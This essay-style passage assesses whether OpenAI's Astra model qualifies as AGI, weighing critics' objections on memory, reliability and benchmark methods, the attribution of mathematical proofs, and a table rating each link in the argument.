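The most important gap may be in Astra's ability to retain what it learns. Forrester says that what Astra learns "dies with the run", and Huxiu reports that the notation Astra invents for one task doesn't carry over to the next. A person who learned a job every morning and forgot it every night would need constant help, however quickly they learned. Good external notes could partly make up for this, as they do for people with poor memories.

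Astra is also much less dependable than its best results suggest. Huxiu reports that it can complete 12-hour tasks on its own with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. Professionals don't finish every task either, so their success rate on the same tasks would be a useful comparison, but an employer would still hesitate to give a 12-hour job to someone with an even chance of failing.

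Walsh objects that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of general intelligence. Marcus expects more trouble with open-ended real-world tasks than with tasks whose answers a computer can check. Huxiu gives the example of an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own, fell behind on the rent, approved time off too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop proves little, and many human owners lose money too, but running a shop is a closer test of Huang's criterion from March than any of Astra's benchmarks.

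Other objections depend on the definition. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who popularised the idea of AGI, thinks that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. That counts against Astra if intelligence means efficient learning, but not if it means being able to do what people can do. Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point doesn't rule out human-level AGI, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would easily qualify. However, he presumably meant only the work he had given it.

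Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that Astra has not achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. But without a stable definition, nobody can show whether Astra is an AGI or not. Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves that it hasn't, since a real AGI would end the debate. But people who use different definitions would go on disagreeing about the same machine.

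By October, critics had turned to how OpenAI obtained its scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attributed Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation. This may be true of some benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the highest ARC-AGI-3 score very well, because the software that raised it contained no hints about the games.

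### Which system did it?

Proofs of famous mathematical problems are among the most impressive evidence for AGI, and they show why auditors have to check exactly which system did what. OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, so people naturally treated it as support for them. But a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and verified it.

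Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check. This is difficult, and the result is good evidence that Astra can do it, but not that Astra could have found the proof. Huang's claim was about Astra, but a different OpenAI system found the proof. The proof would be much better evidence for a claim that OpenAI had an AGI in its laboratory.

The same thing happened in November, when Claude, Anthropic's model, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof makes it harder to argue that AI can't do original mathematics at the highest level, but it doesn't support the case for Astra. Alpöge's contribution would also matter to any claim about what Claude can do alone.

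### From test scores to AGI, link by link

Reynolds gives each link one of three labels. In an invented example, a law firm will accept defects in no more than 3% of reviewed memos. One defect in 200 memos supports the use of the tool, because the true rate is then very probably below 3%. Two defects leave the question unresolved, because the true rate could be slightly above 3%, and eighteen defeat the claim.

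Brockman and Huang did not define AGI, so the table uses a definition close to the term's original meaning. The claim is that Astra, as OpenAI released it in September 2026, has roughly the breadth of cognitive ability of an ordinary adult. The table's labels are judgements, because nobody set a threshold for each link in advance.

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From high scores on these tests to high scores on new tasks of the same kind | Supported | With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% on unpublished games at every level of effort |
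| From one software setup to others | Defeated | At maximum effort, its score fell from 98.6% to 62.7% when it could keep only its notes |
| From unfamiliar games to unfamiliar tasks in general | Unresolved | The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and most real work doesn't |
| From completing a long task to completing such tasks dependably | Defeated for 12-hour tasks | At 80% reliability, Astra manages tasks of about 70 minutes |
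| From learning during a task to keeping what it learned | Defeated for the model alone | What it learns is lost when the task ends, though external notes might help |
| From the abilities tested to the full human range | Unresolved | Some proposed dimensions had no direct evaluation with Astra |
| From the full human range to "is AGI" | Supported | This follows from the definition |

A defender can reasonably repair the second link by narrowing the claim to Astra with its reasoning preserved. The fourth link might look stronger once somebody has measured how dependable people are on the same tasks. The fifth is harder to repair because an ordinary adult can learn something and use it days later. A defender would have to show that Astra can do this with notes, over weeks of varied work.

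Because of the broken links, these results don't establish the claim, though it could still be true. To refute it, a critic has to show that Astra can't do something an AGI must be able to do. By Google DeepMind's standard, a serious gap in learning or memory would be enough. The same gap wouldn't matter under Agüera y Arcas's definition, which requires only that a system can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.
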